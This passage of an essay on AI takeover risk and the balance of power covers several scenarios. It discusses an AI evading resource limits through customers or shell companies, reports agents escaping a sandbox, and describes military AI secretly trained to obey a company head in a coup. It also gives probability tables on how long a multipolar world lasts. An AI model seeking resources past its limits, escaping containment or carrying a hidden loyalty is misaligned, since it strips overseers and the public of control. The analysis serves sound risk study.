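The small penalty stops the system at 100 chips and the large one at 10. But the penalty covers only what the designers thought to count. A clever system could persuade a customer to run its calculations, or set up a separate company that owned the chips. To prevent this, the designers would have to penalise influence in general, which is much harder to define. The limit would also have to survive whenever the system redesigned itself or built a successor.

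Developers already have trouble enforcing simpler limits. In September 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time because its agents had again escaped a "sandbox", a computing environment meant to contain them.

Even a reliable method of limiting what AI systems want would leave two gaps. First, a system built to want little may lose business to one that wants more, so a developer who leaves out the limit gains an advantage. Every developer then faces the defection game again, and inspectors would have to verify a system's inclinations, which is harder than counting its chips. Second, a system with no ambitions of its own might gather resources because its owner told it to. Takahashi's suggestion is most plausible if AI systems themselves are competing for dominance. If governments or companies are competing through obedient AI, the limit would have to include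 refusing orders to gather resources.

### Seizing power from within

A small group could also gain control of a country or company that was already ahead. Forethought calls this danger "human takeover", meaning a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence. A treaty between governments offers little protection, because the group need not build anything the treaty forbids. Foreign deterrence may also fail, because a coup can happen faster than other states can decide how to respond. The group also needs a smaller advantage than it would need to conquer other countries, because it only has to overcome the courts, police and army of one country. If that country leads the world in AI, the group inherits the lead.

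An army might buy its drones and planning software from a single AI company. If the company's head has secretly had the software trained to obey him in a crisis, he doesn't need to win over any officers to stage a coup. Soldiers have stopped past coups by refusing orders, but that can't work when machines do the fighting.

In *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal warns that companies with superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times what the government spent on non-military AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, and the companies understand their systems better than regulators do. Segal finds no stable balance between the companies and the American state. When Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance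 and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk while its model was supporting military operations in Iran. In China, the Communist Party is clearly in command. Segal counts this as a competitive advantage, though it also gives a very small leadership control of the country's AI.

During 2026 the American government showed how quickly it can restrain a company. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order on advanced models that said it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the courts would block mandatory licensing without a basis in statute. But ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from the public. They returned on July 1. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*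 recounts that OpenAI, at the government's request, first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and had to wait until July for approval of a wider release. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from another policy group, FAI, also describes an involuntary licensing system.

These powers protect less against a runaway leader than they seem to, because they govern a model's public release, while an intelligence explosion would depend on how a company uses the model internally. A company that could not release its best system might even use more of its chips for research.

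The powers also move the danger from the companies to the president. In August, the administration finished its framework for reviewing models but did not publish it. Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* for the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration. He notes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers. He imagines that the government could give one political party early access to the best models before an election, or approve one company's model and hold back its competitor's. Nothing suggests that either has happened. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with public disclosure and review by the courts.

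Forethought recommends spreading data centres and chip suppliers across several democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties within each country. A group that seized one company or ministry would then face opponents with equally good systems. But wide access would also help people who want to build biological weapons.

### How long a balance can last

A multipolar world lasts only if it avoids all these dangers every year. Takahashi does not rule out a singleton emerging later, through a shift in power among the developers or the machines, or an event such as a terrorist attack. If a multipolar world has a constant 2% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting 50 years is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

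| Yearly chance of collapse | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 61% |
| 2% | 36% | 13% |
| 5% | 8% | 0.6% |

Eliminating one danger only partly protects a balance of power. If cheating, war, a coup and the escape of an AI system each have a 0.5% chance of ending the balance in a given year, the combined risk is about 2% a year. Eliminating coups completely would raise the balance's chance of lasting 50 years from 37% to 47%. A collapse also might not produce a single dominant power, since a war could leave nobody in charge.

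The risk is unlikely to stay constant, however. It may be highest while AI is improving quickly and the powers do not yet know how strong their rivals are. If the risk is 20% in each of the first three years and 0.1% a year after that, the chance of lasting 50 years is 49%, and nearly all the risk falls in those first three years.

Faster progress could also squeeze many dangerous decisions into a short time. Forethought expects AI to bring a century of technological change in less than a decade. If each year's worth of technological change carries a 2% risk, and ten years' worth happens in one, the risk becomes 18% per calendar year. Leaders would also have less time to think. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

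The surest way to lower the risk is a common authority that can find and stop any forbidden project, even one run by its strongest member. But an authority that no member could resist would come close to being a singleton in Bostrom's wide sense, and anyone who captured it would hold power over all its members. It might not meet his definition if it policed only superintelligence, left taxes, territory and everything else to its members, and couldn't use its inspectors and weapons to take control of those matters too.

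States could also enforce an agreement themselves, sharing inspections while each kept its own ability to sabotage any state that cheated. No single body would then be worth capturing, but the states would still have to agree on what the evidence showed and be willing to act on it. If this cut the yearly risk of the balance failing from 2% to 0.2%, the balance would have about a 90% chance of lasting 50 years but only about a 14% chance of lasting a thousand.
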